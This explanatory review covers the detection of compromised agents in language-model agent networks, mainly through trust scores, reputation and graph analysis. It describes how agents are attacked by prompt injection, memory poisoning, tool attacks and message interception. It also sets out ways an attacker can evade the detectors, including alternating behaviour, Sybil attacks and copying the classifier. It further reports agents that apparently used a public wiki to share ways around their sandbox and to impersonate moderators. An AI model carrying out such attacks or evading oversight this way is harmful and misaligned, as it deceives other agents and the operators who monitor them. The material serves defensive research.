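# Detecting compromised agents in networks of language-model agents with trust scores and graph analysis

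## How language-model agents work in networks and how they are compromised

A language-model agent is a program that uses a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, to carry out a task in steps. It plans, acts through software tools, reads the result and plans again. Several agents can work on one task by sending one another messages, forming an agent network. Each agent builds its answer partly from what the others send, so an attacker who controls one agent can mislead the rest. Researchers have proposed two broad kinds of method for finding the compromised agent. Trust scores are numerical ratings of how much the other agents should rely on a message or an agent. Graph analysis looks for agents that behave abnormally within the communication graph, the map of who can send messages to whom.

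### Agents, links and rounds

*G-Safeguard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) divides an agent into four parts. The model produces the text. The role is a standing instruction, such as "check the arithmetic", which the operator places in the system prompt, ahead of everything else the model reads. Memory holds earlier exchanges and stored knowledge, and tools connect the agent to software such as search engines and document readers. An attacker can get in through the role, the memory or the tools.

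In the communication graph, each agent is a node, and a directed edge, or link, runs from one agent to another if the first can send the second a message. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) count any channel through which one agent affects another as a link, including a file that both can read and write.

Work proceeds in rounds. A user asks a question and every agent drafts an answer. In the next round each agent reads the question again together with the latest messages from the agents that have a link to it, and writes a new message. Leaving memory and tools aside, the step is:

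R_i(t+1) = LLM(question, {R_j(t) : agent j has a link to agent i})

Here R_i(t) is the message of agent i in round t. In one-way layouts such as a chain, the agents can instead take turns within a round, each waiting until all the agents upstream have finished. After a set number of rounds, the network can reach a single answer by taking a majority vote, having one agent summarise the discussion, or using the last agent's message. A compromised agent decides the outcome alone if it writes the summary, or if it is at the end of a chain and the last message is the answer. A vote is harder to corrupt because the attacker has to change the answers of some of the other agents.

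Four layouts recur in the experiments. With eight agents, three of them look like this:

```
Chain     1 -> 2 -> 3 -> 4 -> 5 -> 6 -> 7 -> 8

Tree               1
                 /   \
                2     3
               / \   / \
              4   5 6   7
             /
            8

Star          2   3   4
               \  |  /
            8 --- 1 --- 5
                 / \
                7   6
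```

In the complete layout, every agent is linked to every other. With eight agents, that makes 28 links, compared with seven in each of the drawings. Experimenters also use random graphs with a number of links between these two.

A false answer has more paths to spread along when a network has more links. Wang and colleagues planted attackers in networks that answered CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge. With DeepSeek-V3 as the model, about 24% of agents gave wrong answers before the first exchange. After three rounds, the share was 55% in a chain, 63% in a tree, 74% in a star and 76% in random graphs. With GPT-4o-mini, the layout mattered less, and the shares ended between 45% and 54%. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, wrong answers hardly spread among the DeepSeek-V3 agents. The comparison between the two question sets is loose, because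 the attackers on GSM8K were told only to contradict the others, while those on CommonsenseQA argued for one particular wrong answer.

Companies have been slower than laboratories to build such networks. Reid and colleagues, writing for the Australian government in August 2026, found that the firms they consulted rarely connected agents on purpose. Coding tools were an exception. In these tools, a lead agent hands out sub-tasks to worker agents, forming a star network. Agents with different owners could also interact by accident through shared documents and calendars.

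### Routes of compromise

Prompt injection puts hostile text among the instructions an agent follows. The attacker may write the text directly into the prompt or leave it in a web page or email that the agent will read.

Memory poisoning plants false records of past conversations, or false documents in a database the agent consults. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) describes how a document retrieved during a routine search can corrupt an agent's memory and change its behaviour weeks later, in an unrelated session. In MINJA, one of the attacks the survey covers, the attacker plants false memories without access to the memory store, only by sending the agent ordinary-looking queries. This succeeded in 98.2% of attempts.

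In a tool attack, a hostile instruction reaches an agent through the software it calls. The instruction may be in the result a tool returns or in the description the agent reads to learn what the tool is for.

An attacker can also alter messages between agents without compromising any of the agents. A detector that reads only the delivered text would then wrongly flag the sender for something it did not write. Comparing the sent and received messages would expose the change, provided the attacker cannot tamper with both copies.

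Most experiments behind the graph methods start with agents that are already compromised. Wang and colleagues gave chosen agents hostile prompts rather than hacking them. For prompt injection, the system prompt told the agent to talk the others into a supplied answer and to hide where the answer came from. For tool attacks, it told the agent to find the instruction buried in a tool's output and pass it on. The prompt for memory attacks was milder. It supplied false passages as context and told the agent to answer from them and convince the others, so such an agent may argue much as an honest one would. Two later detection papers, *BlindGuard* (Miao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) and *INFA-GUARD* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2026), reused these prompts. Good results across all three papers are therefore weaker evidence that the methods can detect attacks written in another style.

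Agents can also spread hostile text by copying it. In September 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its internal testing system, GPT-Red, had found prompt injections that spread like a computer worm, with agents copying them into their own emails and files (Cross, 2026, *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections*). This happened in simulation, and OpenAI saw no effect outside it. Researchers at Anthropic and the Swiss university EPFL got similar "mind viruses" to spread through the prompt files that agents keep between sessions, but a one-paragraph warning cut the spread to almost nothing (The Hacker News, 2026, *AI "Mind Viruses" Can Spread Between Agents Through Persistent Prompt Files*).

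The best-documented case among running agents in 2026 had no known attacker. Four researchers found about 18,000 posts on the public internet, most of them on a little-used German wiki, from agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. Their report, collusion.wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*, describes agents sharing answers and ways around the restrictions of their sandbox, the closed environment they ran in. The agents were apparently supposed to read the internet without writing to it. The first successful post to the wiki dates from 24 May, and from 16 June agents that met a question early posted answers that others then used, according to Xinhua's *Study says OpenAI-linked AI agents used wiki to communicate, collaborate* (2026). The researchers had access only to the public posts and called their analysis preliminary. OpenAI said it had no chance to review the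 report before publication. The wiki was a link nobody had designed, which is a problem for anyone monitoring a communication graph. Some agents also impersonated the site's moderators, so the names on the messages did not reliably show who wrote them.

### Compromised, faulty and infected agents

An agent that sends a wrong answer may be compromised, faulty or infected. An attacker controls a compromised agent or has corrupted its prompt, memory or tools. A faulty agent makes mistakes without an attacker's involvement. Language models invent facts, lose track of long tasks and react to small changes in wording, as Reid and colleagues note, and several copies of one agent can share the same flaw. An infected agent worked properly until it read a compromised agent's messages, which it now repeats.

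An example with eight agents illustrates the difference. They answer a multiple-choice question in a complete layout, and the most common answer wins. The correct answer is B, but agents 6, 7 and 8 are compromised and push C. These numbers are typical of published experiments. Wang and colleagues trained one version of their detector on networks of eight agents, and Miao and colleagues compromised exactly three agents in every test. The last column shows invented detector scores, with higher scores meaning more suspicion.

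| Agent | Condition | First answer | After one exchange | Suspicion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | sound | B | B | 0.1 |
| 2 | sound | B | B | 0.2 |
| 3 | sound | B | B | 0.3 |
| 4 | infected | B | C | 0.7 |
| 5 | faulty | D | D | 0.6 |
| 6 | compromised | C | C | 0.9 |
| 7 | compromised | C | C | 0.8 |
| 8 | compromised | C | C | 0.4 |

At first B wins with four votes to C's three, and agent 5 votes for D. Then agent 4 switches from B to C, and C wins by four to three. The attacker needed to switch only one agent's vote because agent 5's had already gone to D.

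Simple detection rules misclassify agents here. A rule that flags every wrong answer catches all three compromised agents, but it also flags agents 4 and 5. A rule that flags disagreement with the majority is worse, since after the exchange it flags agents 1, 2, 3 and 5 and none of the attackers. The history helps a little, because agent 4 changed its answer after reading the others, while agents 6, 7 and 8 kept theirs. But agents 1, 2 and 3 also kept theirs, and an attacker could give the right answer first and switch later.

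The distinction between compromised and infected agents also affects treatment. When Zhou and colleagues treated only the compromised agents, misbehaviour after three rounds was higher than when they treated both groups, by 11% for memory attacks and 30% for tool attacks. The infected agents had kept repeating the false answer without its source. Zhou and colleagues count an agent as infected if no attacker controls it, its first answer was right and a later one is wrong. That test is easy to apply in an experiment, but it also counts an agent that made a mistake on its own.

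### What a detector has to work with

Nearly every detection method uses the text of the messages, usually as embeddings, which are lists of numbers that are similar for texts with similar meanings. Graph methods also use the record of who wrote to whom. Some methods build a reputation for each agent from past outcomes, which requires someone to have checked earlier answers. Others collect ratings that agents give one another, although the attacker then controls some of the raters. A few read the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. Operators normally have to run the model themselves to do this, because a model such as GPT-4o-mini, which customers use over the internet, does not expose its activations.

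The data available to a detector depends largely on who owns the network. Reid and colleagues distinguish networks with a single owner, networks in which several organisations accept common rules, and open environments where agents interact with unknown agents that nobody vouches for. A single owner can log everything, but a detector in an open environment may have little more than the messages sent to its own side.

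Every method also rests on assumptions about the attacker, sometimes unstated, such as how many agents are compromised. Miao and colleagues gave their detector a detection budget of three, so it always flags the three most suspicious agents, and there were exactly three attackers. An operator would not usually know that number, and if no agent is compromised, the same rule still cuts off three agents.

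An attacker who knows how the detector works can write messages to evade it. The worst case is a Byzantine agent, which may do anything, including telling different agents different things. Collusion undermines any method that treats agreement as independent evidence. Agents 6, 7 and 8 can back one another's answers, or one of them can behave so strangely that the detector focuses on it and overlooks the other two. A single owner knows how many agents it started, but in an open network one attacker may pose as many agents, which is called a Sybil attack. Three compromised agents out of eight can then become thirty out of thirty-five.

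### Measuring detection and harm

AUC is the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen compromised agent a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen agent that is not compromised, so random guessing gives 50%. The example has three compromised agents and five others, which makes 15 pairs. Agents 6 and 7 score higher than all five others, while agent 8 scores higher than agents 1, 2 and 3 but lower than agents 4 and 5. The detector therefore ranks 13 of the 15 pairs correctly, an AUC of 87%. If the infected agent also counted as a target, the same scores would rank 15 of 16 pairs correctly, an AUC of 94%. Two papers that label infected agents differently can therefore report different AUCs for equally good detectors.

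Choosing which agents to cut off requires a budget or a threshold as well as a ranking. With a budget of three, the detector flags agents 6, 7 and 4. Precision, the share of flagged agents that are compromised, is two thirds. Recall, the share of compromised agents that the detector flags, is also two thirds. F1, calculated as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), is therefore two thirds as well. The false positive rate, the share of non-compromised agents that the detector flags, is one in five. Flagging every agent that scores above 0.35 instead would catch all three compromised agents and raise F1 to 0.75, but it would double the false positive rate to 40%.

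The attack success rate (ASR) measures harm, and it needs the most care because its definition varies. Wang and colleagues define it as the share of agents that behave maliciously or incorrectly, but elsewhere it can mean the share of tasks that the network gets wrong. In the example, five of the eight agents are wrong after the exchange, so the agent-level ASR rises from 50% to 62.5%, while the task-level ASR for that one question rises from 0% to 100%.

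The gap also appears in real data. Zhou and colleagues report both the agent-level rate and the share of tasks in which the network withstood the attack. On MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, they tested Inspector, a defence in which a separate agent reviews and corrects messages. With GPT-4o-mini and three rounds of messages, 19.2% of agents misbehaved, but the majority vote was wrong on 37.3% of the questions. Comparing the first figure with another paper's task-level rate would make Inspector look about twice as good as it was.

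Even for the agent-level rate, it is unclear whether planted attackers count. In some of Wang and colleagues' runs, the rate is zero before the first exchange, although attackers are already in place, which suggests that it excludes them. Excluding agents 6, 7 and 8 lowers the example's rate from 62.5% to 40%, or two of the five remaining agents. One of those two is agent 5, which no attacker ever contacted.

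## Scoring messages on separate dimensions of trust

An agent can be reliable in one respect and unreliable in another, and a single trust score hides the difference. Researchers who studied networks of software agents ran into this problem well before language models. Sabater and Sierra, in *REGRET*, give the example of an airline, whose good name sums up separate reputations for its planes, its handling of luggage and its food. They combine such aspects in a weighted sum. For one buyer, the reputation of a seller might be:

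good seller = 0.2 × delivery + 0.2 × price + 0.6 × product quality

Each aspect is scored from −1 to +1, and another buyer may choose different weights. Because the weighted scores are added together, a high score on one aspect can offset a low score on another. A seller with perfect marks for delivery and price but −0.5 for quality still scores +0.1 overall. A shopper may accept that tradeoff, but an attacker can exploit it by scoring well on the easy aspects to offset the penalty for a lie.

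*FIRE* (Huynh, Jennings and Shadbolt, 2004) rates an agent's price, quality and delivery separately. Each rating combines the rating agent's own experience, rules about roles, reports from witnesses, and references that the rated agent supplies about itself. In simulations, agents using FIRE gained about 40% more from their dealings than agents using SPORAS, an earlier system with one public score per participant. Huynh and colleagues attribute the gain to the extra weight FIRE gives to an agent's own experience, so the result is little evidence that rating each aspect separately helps. All the simulated agents also reported honestly.

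Messages have to be scored on different aspects than sellers, and recent work takes these aspects from the philosophy of language. *Logic and Conversation* (Grice, 1975) argues that people normally expect each other to cooperate in conversation. Grice grouped these expectations, which he called maxims, under four headings: give as much information as the exchange needs and no more (quantity), try to say what is true (quality), be relevant (relation), and be clear, brief and orderly (manner). He considered making a false statement a worse fault than being long-winded.

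Attackers do not cooperate, and Grice noted that a speaker who quietly breaks a maxim may mislead. *Strategic Dialogue Assessment* (2025) applies the maxims to uncooperative dialogue, where speakers appear to follow them because doing so makes them credible. A detector built on the maxims is therefore most likely to catch attackers who don't try to appear cooperative.

### How A-Trust scores a message

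*To trust or not to trust* (He, Dai and colleagues, 2025) draws on Grice to define six dimensions of trust for messages between language-model agents: factual accuracy, logical consistency, relevance to the task, freedom from bias, clarity, and quality. "Quality" here means good writing, whereas Grice used the word for truth. None of the six covers Grice's requirement to say enough, so an agent that leaves out a crucial fact can still pass every test.

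The Trust Violation dataset, built to train a detector, contains more than 20,000 messages, each violating exactly one dimension of trust or none. The false statements come from FEVER, a fact-checking collection, and the biased ones from StereoSet, a collection of stereotypes. GPT-4o wrote the messages for the other four dimensions. Each message has a context consisting of an uncompromised agent's profile and a task in mathematics, coding or general knowledge. Many violations are blatant. In one example, the task is to calculate what Walter earns by selling his apples, and the reply is about honey that never spoils, ancient pottery and monarch butterflies.

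The method, A-Trust, measures how a model attends to the message while reading it, rather than prompting a model to judge it. A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, many units called attention heads each compute weights that determine how much the model draws on each earlier token. In most of the tests, the model reading the messages was Llama 3.1-8B, a small open model with 32 layers of 32 heads each.

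The reader model receives the context followed by the message. For each head h in each layer l, A-Trust takes the weights α that run from the last token of the input back to the n tokens of the message, and computes their geometric mean:

A(l,h) = (α₁ × α₂ × … × αₙ)^(1/n)

For three tokens with attention weights of 0.04, 0.01 and 0.0025, the geometric mean is 0.01 and the ordinary average is 0.0175. A single token with a large weight raises the geometric mean less than it raises the average. A-Trust then averages A(l,h) over the 32 layers, which leaves 32 numbers per message, one for each head position.

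Six logistic regressions turn these numbers into scores, one for each dimension r:

score_r = 1 / (1 + exp(−(b_r + w_r,1 A(1) + … + w_r,32 A(32))))

Here A(h) is the layer average for head h, and b and w are constants learned in training. He and colleagues trained each regression on 1,500 messages that violate its dimension and 1,500 from the other classes. The score is the estimated probability of a violation, so a higher "trust score" means less trust.

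The reader model is separate from the agents, so the operator doesn't need access to the agents' internals. With GPT-4o as the agents' model and Llama 3.1-8B as the reader, A-Trust flagged between 79% and 89% of malicious messages. It took an average of 0.41 seconds to score a message. Asking GPT-4o to rate the same six dimensions took 11.7 seconds and separated good messages from bad ones less well.

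It is less certain why attention should reveal bad messages. He et al. found that messages with violations drew more attention than sound ones, and that some heads responded to particular faults, such as head 2 to irrelevance and head 21 to unclear writing. They suggest that the model gives extra attention to conflicts and errors. Message length could explain part of the effect. Attention weights over the whole input add up to one, so in the same context a short message gets more attention per token than a long one. In the paper's examples, one false message consists only of the claim that Kim Jong-il is alive, while the sound message is three paragraphs long. A statistical test confirmed that the heads predict factual violations, but such a test can't separate the effect of falsehood from that of brevity.

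### Thresholds and the outside fact checker

A-Trust flags a message if any of its six scores exceeds the threshold for that dimension, and the surrounding trust management system then deletes the message before it reaches the other agents. He and colleagues chose each threshold on the Trust Violation dataset. They maximised the share of violations flagged plus the share of other messages accepted, minus the two matching error rates. Since each error rate is one minus one of the success rates, the sum reduces to:

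2 × (share of violations flagged − share of non-violations flagged)

The rule thus gives a percentage point of missed attacks the same weight as a percentage point of false alarms. This weighting is questionable in a network where attacks are rare.

A small model may not know whether a claim is true, so the system uses web search to check some factual claims. If the factual score is below a lower threshold, the system accepts the message on this dimension, and if it is above an upper threshold, the system rejects the message at once. For scores in between, it calls Gemini 2.0 Flash, a Google model connected to web search, to check the claims. The search is a trusted reference as long as the attacker can't influence the pages it finds. If the small model scores a falsehood below the lower threshold, the system accepts it on this dimension without a search.

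### Detection by layout and attack

The main tests used four agents arranged in a chain or a complete graph, and a tree of two parents with two children each. All agents ran on Llama 3.1-8B. The tasks were physics questions from MMLU, general questions from StrategyQA, mathematics problems from MATH-500 and programming problems from MBPP.

He and colleagues ran four attacks. In the interception attack, called agent-in-the-middle, the attacker rewrites messages on their way to or from a victim to make the network refuse its task. AutoTransform turns an agent's role description into a malicious one. AutoInject inserts errors into what an agent has written. In the NetSafe attack, an agent spreads misinformation. The table gives the lowest and highest share of malicious messages that A-Trust flagged across the four question sets. The last column covers both baselines, which are GPT-4o's ratings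 and perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is to a language model.

| Attack | Chain | Tree | Complete | Baselines, all layouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interception | 83.6–85.7% | 82.7–86.2% | 79.5–87.1% | 43.1–67.7% |
| AutoTransform | 77.5–83.7% | 80.5–85.5% | 78.5–88.3% | 48.1–66.5% |
| AutoInject | 85.6–90.1% | 83.6–89.3% | 83.2–90.4% | 53.1–67.4% |
| NetSafe | 77.1–81.5% | 78.5–83.8% | 77.2–84.5% | 43.5–67.2% |

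The layout made little difference to A-Trust's results, which is unsurprising because it scores messages one at a time. A-Trust caught more attacks than perplexity did, but the comparison somewhat favors A-Trust, because perplexity also flagged fewer sound messages and might have caught more attacks with a lower threshold. That caveat does not apply to GPT-4o's ratings in the chain layout, where they flagged about as many sound messages as A-Trust did but caught only 50% to 65% of the malicious ones.

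The effect of filtering on the final answers depends on the attack. For interception, the attack success rate (ASR) is the share of tasks the network refuses, and filtering reduced it from 94.6% to 23.5% on the physics questions in the complete layout. For the other attacks, the ASR is the share of wrong answers, including those the network would have got wrong without an attack. Under AutoInject, filtering reduced it from 74.5% to 49.1%. Without any attack, the same network got 39.6% of the questions wrong, or 42.6% with the filter running, so the filter prevented most of the errors that AutoInject added.

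A-Trust still flagged most intercepted messages when the attacker controlled most of the network. With one, two and three of the four agents compromised, it flagged 85.4%, 81.5% and 77.6% of them in the same setting. The ASR for interception was 23.5%, 26.1% and 28.4%, compared with 94.6% to 97.2% without a filter. (He and colleagues write that it stayed below 25%, but their table shows higher rates for two and three compromised agents.) Three compromised agents gain nothing by agreeing with one another, because A-Trust doesn't count votes. However, with three agents under AutoInject, 54.2% of answers were still wrong.

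### False alarms from six tests at once

Every added dimension is another chance to delete a sound message. He and colleagues report these rates for single thresholds on the Trust Violation dataset, before any fact checker steps in:

| Dimension | Threshold | Violations flagged | Non-violations flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 0.73 | 99% | 2% |
| Clarity | 0.95 | 98% | 9% |
| Quality | 0.70 | 95% | 6% |
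| Logic | 0.60 | 95% | 9% |
| Bias | 0.35 | 93% | 10% |
| Facts | 0.56 | 91% | 33% |

The tests work best on faults an attacker can easily avoid. In the eight-agent example of the previous section, agents 6, 7 and 8 push the wrong answer C. If they argue for it clearly, politely and in good English, their messages may fail only on factual accuracy, and the test for that dimension wrongly flags a third of factually accurate messages.

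A sound message gets through only if it passes all six tests. If their errors were independent, the share of sound messages flagged would be:

1 − (0.98 × 0.91 × 0.94 × 0.91 × 0.90 × 0.67) ≈ 0.54

More than half of all sound messages would be removed. Eliminating every factual false alarm would only reduce that share to 31%. Yet in the running networks, A-Trust flagged only about 5% to 15% of clean messages.

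Overlapping errors explain some of the gap. All six regressions use the same 32 numbers, so one odd message may set off several tests but count as only one false alarm. But overlap can't bring the combined false-alarm rate below the highest rate of any single test, which is 33% with facts and 10% without them. In the main tests the clean rate was between 6.7% and 9.6%, so something else must also have lowered it.

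One likely reason is that He and colleagues' non-violations for each regression include messages that violate one of the other five dimensions. If the factual test flags a true but ungrammatical message, that counts as a false alarm, although the quality test would probably have deleted the message anyway. Ordinary messages from sound agents have fewer such faults. The clean rate also covers only questions that the network answered correctly, where the messages were presumably better than average. Sound agents struggling with a hard question may lose more of their messages than the reported rate suggests.

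Even a false-positive rate below 10% matters when few agents are compromised. In the interception results on the physics questions, A-Trust flagged 85.4% of malicious messages and 9.6% of clean ones. If one agent in four is compromised and all agents send the same number of messages, about a quarter of the deleted messages come from uncompromised agents. If one agent in a hundred is compromised, that share rises to 92%.

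Accuracy fell moderately. He and colleagues put the drop at under 2%, but in their tables the error rate without an attack rose by as much as 4.1 points, from 28.7% to 32.8% on the programming tasks in the complete layout. The results without an attack also got worse in the runs with more compromised agents. On the physics questions, the share of clean messages flagged rose from 9.6% to 14.8%. This is strange because that condition should contain no attack, and He and colleagues don't explain it.

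### The agent record and the part-time attacker

The system also keeps a record for each agent of the time, six scores and violations of every message it has sent. He et al. used these records to test a simple rule that removes an agent if more than 80% of its messages over the latest 20 queries were flagged. The rule caught every malicious agent in every setting and removed no sound agents in the runs without attacks.

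Repeated chances to reach the threshold for removal can explain the perfect result, even though A-Trust flagged only 77% to 79% of the messages in several settings, which is below that threshold. Suppose an agent sends one message per query and A-Trust flags each with a probability of 77%. Any window of 20 queries then has a 29% chance of containing the 17 flags needed for removal. Over several hundred queries, some window is almost certain to reach that number.

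An attacker who misbehaves only half the time is much safer. If A-Trust flags 85% of malicious messages and 9% of sound ones, the agent's overall rate is:

0.5 × 85% + 0.5 × 9% = 47%

That is far below 80%, so the agent stays. If the agent strictly alternates between malicious and sound messages, each window contains ten of each. Even if A-Trust flagged all ten malicious messages, it would also have to flag seven of the ten sound ones by mistake to remove the agent. At these rates, the flagged share stays below 80% on average as long as fewer than about 93% of the agent's messages are malicious. The message filter would still miss about 15% of the malicious messages, and the attacker could keep sending them indefinitely.

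He and colleagues nevertheless call their system robust to attackers who first build up trust and then turn. They argue that the filter catches the malicious messages while the record exposes the agent, even after a short burst. They did not test such an attack. As evidence they cite the removal experiment, which had persistent attackers. Sabater and Sierra did test an agent that turns, a seller who behaved well for 66 dealings and cheated in the next 134. Their model used only the latest 20 ratings and soon lowered the seller's reputation. But the seller never went back to honest dealing, so they did not test alternation either. *DynaTrust* (2026) assumes a harder opponent, which behaves normally in routine work and attacks only when particular queries come up.

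He and colleagues also give a weak answer to the problem of attackers who tune messages to evade the scores. They argue that such an attacker would need access to the trust system, which is hidden inside the network. However, Llama 3.1-8B is freely available and their dataset and code are online, so an attacker could train a close copy of the six regressions and test messages against it in private. He and colleagues concede elsewhere that subtle malice in well-formed messages is harder to catch, but expect it to do limited harm. That seems optimistic for a network that decides by vote, where one plausible wrong answer can change the outcome.

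When an attacker intercepts and alters a sound agent's messages, any violations in them count against that agent because it is the named sender. Removing the agent did stop this attack, because the attacker no longer had its messages to rewrite. On the physics questions in the complete layout, the attack success rate fell from 23.5% to 1.4%. But an attacker able to move to another link could use the same rule to get sound agents expelled one after another.

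### Other ways to combine dimensions

If a message is deleted whenever it fails any one test, the false alarms from each test add up, but averaging the scores can hide a severe failure behind good results. Later frameworks have mostly kept some form of average. *Agoran* (2025), a marketplace of agents for mobile networks, adds a satisfaction score to a coherence score, with weights that the user sets. In *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (2026), a study of repeated negotiations, the language model that assesses the others chooses the weights for five measures of behaviour. It must use the same weights for everyone it assesses in a round but can change them in the next, which would give a compromised assessor an easy way to favour its allies.

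*AgentAudit* (2026) adds a safeguard to the weighted sum. It combines ten scores into a total out of 100, but caps the total at 30 if security, tool faithfulness or execution integrity scores 29.9 or less. Security has a weight of 0.08, so an agent with 20 for security and 100 for everything else would get 93.6 without the cap and 30 with it. Instruction integrity has a weight of 0.15 but triggers no cap, so an agent with zero for it and 100 for everything else would still get 85. That combination may be rare, since a misread instruction tends to spoil the later steps too. The weights are defaults that nobody has yet calibrated against data.

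Nipu, Mitra and colleagues (2026), in *Trust-Gated Capability Control*, use a formula that stays close to the lowest score. They rate an agent on five layers, which cover its knowledge, behaviour, role, social conduct and compliance with institutional rules. With weights α that add up to one, the combined trust is:

Φ = (α₁T₁^p + … + α₅T₅^p)^(1/p), with p below zero

The more negative p is, the closer Φ comes to the score of the weakest layer, and the less good behaviour can compensate for unreliable knowledge. In the simulation, p is −6, and an agent loses its riskier permissions when Φ falls below 0.55. If an agent scores 0.75 on four layers and 0.125 on the fifth, with equal weights, its ordinary average is 0.625, which would let it keep those permissions. The formula gives 0.16, so the agent loses them.

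Two additions make the scheme stricter. A low score on a basic layer, such as knowledge, also lowers the scores of the layers that depend on it. More weight also goes to whichever layer has recently caused the most harm, which requires someone to trace each failure to its cause. In the simulation, an agent whose knowledge became unreliable while its behaviour stayed agreeable lost its permissions after 3.1 steps on average. However, the simulation covered only one agent and used made-up pass and fail signals, without any language model or messages.

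The strictness may also penalize honest agents. Failures count three times as much as successes, so an agent that passes 90% of its checks settles at a score of 0.75 on each layer. If the other four layers depended fully on knowledge, their effective scores would drop to about 0.56, and Φ would be about 0.58. An honest agent would then be just above the cut-off, and a few chance failures in a row could make it lose its permissions.

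The harm a false alarm does depends on how the system responds to it. *Tool-MAD* (2026), a system in which agents debate whether a claim is true, scores each answer for faithfulness to the retrieved evidence (threshold 0.7) and relevance to the question (threshold 0.8). If an answer fails either test, the system adds another round of debate and deletes nothing. This gives a sound agent another chance to make its case, but a compromised agent gets the same chance and can prolong the debate.

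Some researchers prefer to keep the dimensions of trust separate. *Blockchain Empowered Trustworthy Agent Networks* (2026) proposes to evaluate a whole network on five dimensions, from who may join to how agents settle their accounts. Others divide trust by subject. *TrustFlow* (2026) gives each agent a reputation for each topic. In *Deterministic Conflict Resolution for Shared Memory in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), an agent trusted in coding starts again at a neutral 0.5 when it first acts in medicine. This prevents an attacker from building up trust on easy tasks and using it on important ones, but it also gives no credit to a capable agent that is new to a field.

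Xia and Wang (2026), in *When Should Agent Trust Be Conditional?*, studied what happens when a system relaxes that separation. Records for a single skill are often thin, so it's tempting to borrow evidence from related skills, at a discount β. For two skills, the estimate for the target skill is:

trust = (n₁s₁ + β n₂s₂) / (n₁ + β n₂)

Here n₁ is the number of tasks the agent has done in the target skill and s₁ is its average result on them, while n₂ and s₂ are the same quantities for the other skill. If the agent has never tried the target skill, n₁ is zero, the discount factor β cancels out, and the estimate equals s₂. An attacker can therefore get a perfect score in the target skill from one success at an easy task in the other skill.

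In their experiment, such an attacker got itself chosen and raised the average loss in competence from 0 to 0.94 on a scale of 0 to 1. Xia and Wang show that refusing to borrow for agents with no record in the target skill limits the attack, but an attacker can get around this by attempting one task in that skill. By their formula, with β at 0.1, an agent that failed its only task in the target skill but succeeded at 100 easy tasks in other skills still scores 0.91.

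## Building an agent's reputation from its past answers

An agent's reputation is a score based on its past answers that determines how much weight its next answer gets. It can catch a lie that is fluent and relevant, because the agent's score still drops once someone finds the answer false. The method works only if someone checks the answers and the agent keeps behaving as it did before.

### The beta score and forgetting

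Jøsang and Ismail (2002), in *The Beta Reputation System*, proposed a formula for online trading that researchers still use as a baseline for language-model agents:

score = (good + 1) / (good + bad + 2)

An agent's score is its number of good answers plus one, divided by its total number of answers plus two. An agent with no record therefore scores 0.5, and one with seven good answers and one bad answer scores 0.8. The formula assumes that the agent has a fixed but unknown chance of giving a good answer, and that every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely before any evidence. Each verdict on an answer updates these likelihoods, which form a beta distribution, and the score is the distribution's average. A half-right answer can add 0.5 to both the good and bad counts.

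The score doesn't show how much evidence is behind it. An agent with 100 good answers out of 200 scores 0.5, the same as a newcomer. The formula also assumes that the chance of a good answer never changes, as ElSalamouny et al. (2009) point out, and this assumption fails when an attacker takes over an agent.

Jøsang and Ismail address this with a forgetting factor λ between 0 and 1. Before each new verdict, the system multiplies both counts by λ, so old answers gradually lose weight. The table shows an agent that gives 40 good answers, then 10 bad ones, then 3 good ones.

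| Record so far | Nothing forgotten | λ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 40 good | 0.98 | 0.92 |
| then 10 bad | 0.79 | 0.37 |
| then 3 good | 0.80 | 0.52 |

Without forgetting, this agent could give 40 bad answers before its score fell below 0.5. With a forgetting factor λ of 0.9, the score falls below 0.5 at the seventh bad answer. But forgetting can help the attacker too, since three good answers after the bad run are enough to lift the score back above 0.5. Forgetting also limits how much trust a long record can earn. At this λ, neither the good nor the bad count can exceed 10, so even a perfect agent never scores above 0.92.

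### Sharing out the reward for a team's answer

The beta formula requires each agent's own answers to be judged, but in an agent network, often only the final answer is judged. The credit or blame for that answer must then be assigned to individual agents. *An Adversary-Resistant Multi-Agent LLM System via Credibility Scoring* (Ebrahimi, Dehghankar and Asudeh, 2025) does this with a credibility score (CrS) for each agent, which starts at 0.5.

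Once the agents have settled on their answers, the system combines them in one of two ways. It can average the answers' embeddings, weighted by the agents' credibility scores, and return the answer closest to that average. Persuasive arguments can't sway this formula, but it compares texts by similarity, and two calculations that differ in one digit may have nearly the same embedding. Alternatively, the system can pass the answers and credibility scores to a coordinator, a language model that writes the final answer. The coordinator can read the agents' arguments, so misleading ones can affect its answer.

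The team receives a reward between −1 and +1 for its final answer, and each agent receives a contribution score for its part in the result. When the agents don't communicate, this score is the Shapley value from game theory, which is the change in reward when the agent joins the team, averaged over every order in which the agents could join one at a time.

In one example, three agents decide by majority, and agents 1 and 2 are right while agent 3 is wrong. The reward is +1 for a right team answer, −1 for a wrong one, and 0 for a tie or an empty team. If agent 3 joins first, the reward drops from 0 to −1. If it joins second, a right answer becomes a tie and the reward drops from 1 to 0. If it joins last, the reward doesn't change. Each case covers a third of the possible joining orders, so agent 3's value, the average change in reward when it joins, is −2/3. Agents 1 and 2 get 5/6 each, and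 the three values add up to the team's reward of 1.

The calculation needs the reward for every non-empty subset of agents, which means 31 subsets for five agents. If the agents talk to one another, each subset would have to hold its own discussion. In that case, Ebrahimi and colleagues instead ask a second language model, the judge, to read the discussion and estimate each agent's contribution. The agents never see these numbers.

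The last step updates the credibility score, with η as the learning rate:

new CrS = CrS × (1 + η × contribution × reward)

As printed, this formula doesn't fit the Shapley value. If agents 2 and 3 are both wrong, the team's reward is −1. Agent 1, the only honest one, has a Shapley value of +2/3, and the other two have −5/6 each. Multiplying these values by the reward reverses their signs, so agent 1 loses credibility and the two wrong agents gain it. Elsewhere in the paper, contribution means how much influence an agent had, whether good or bad, so the update may never have used the signed values in this form.

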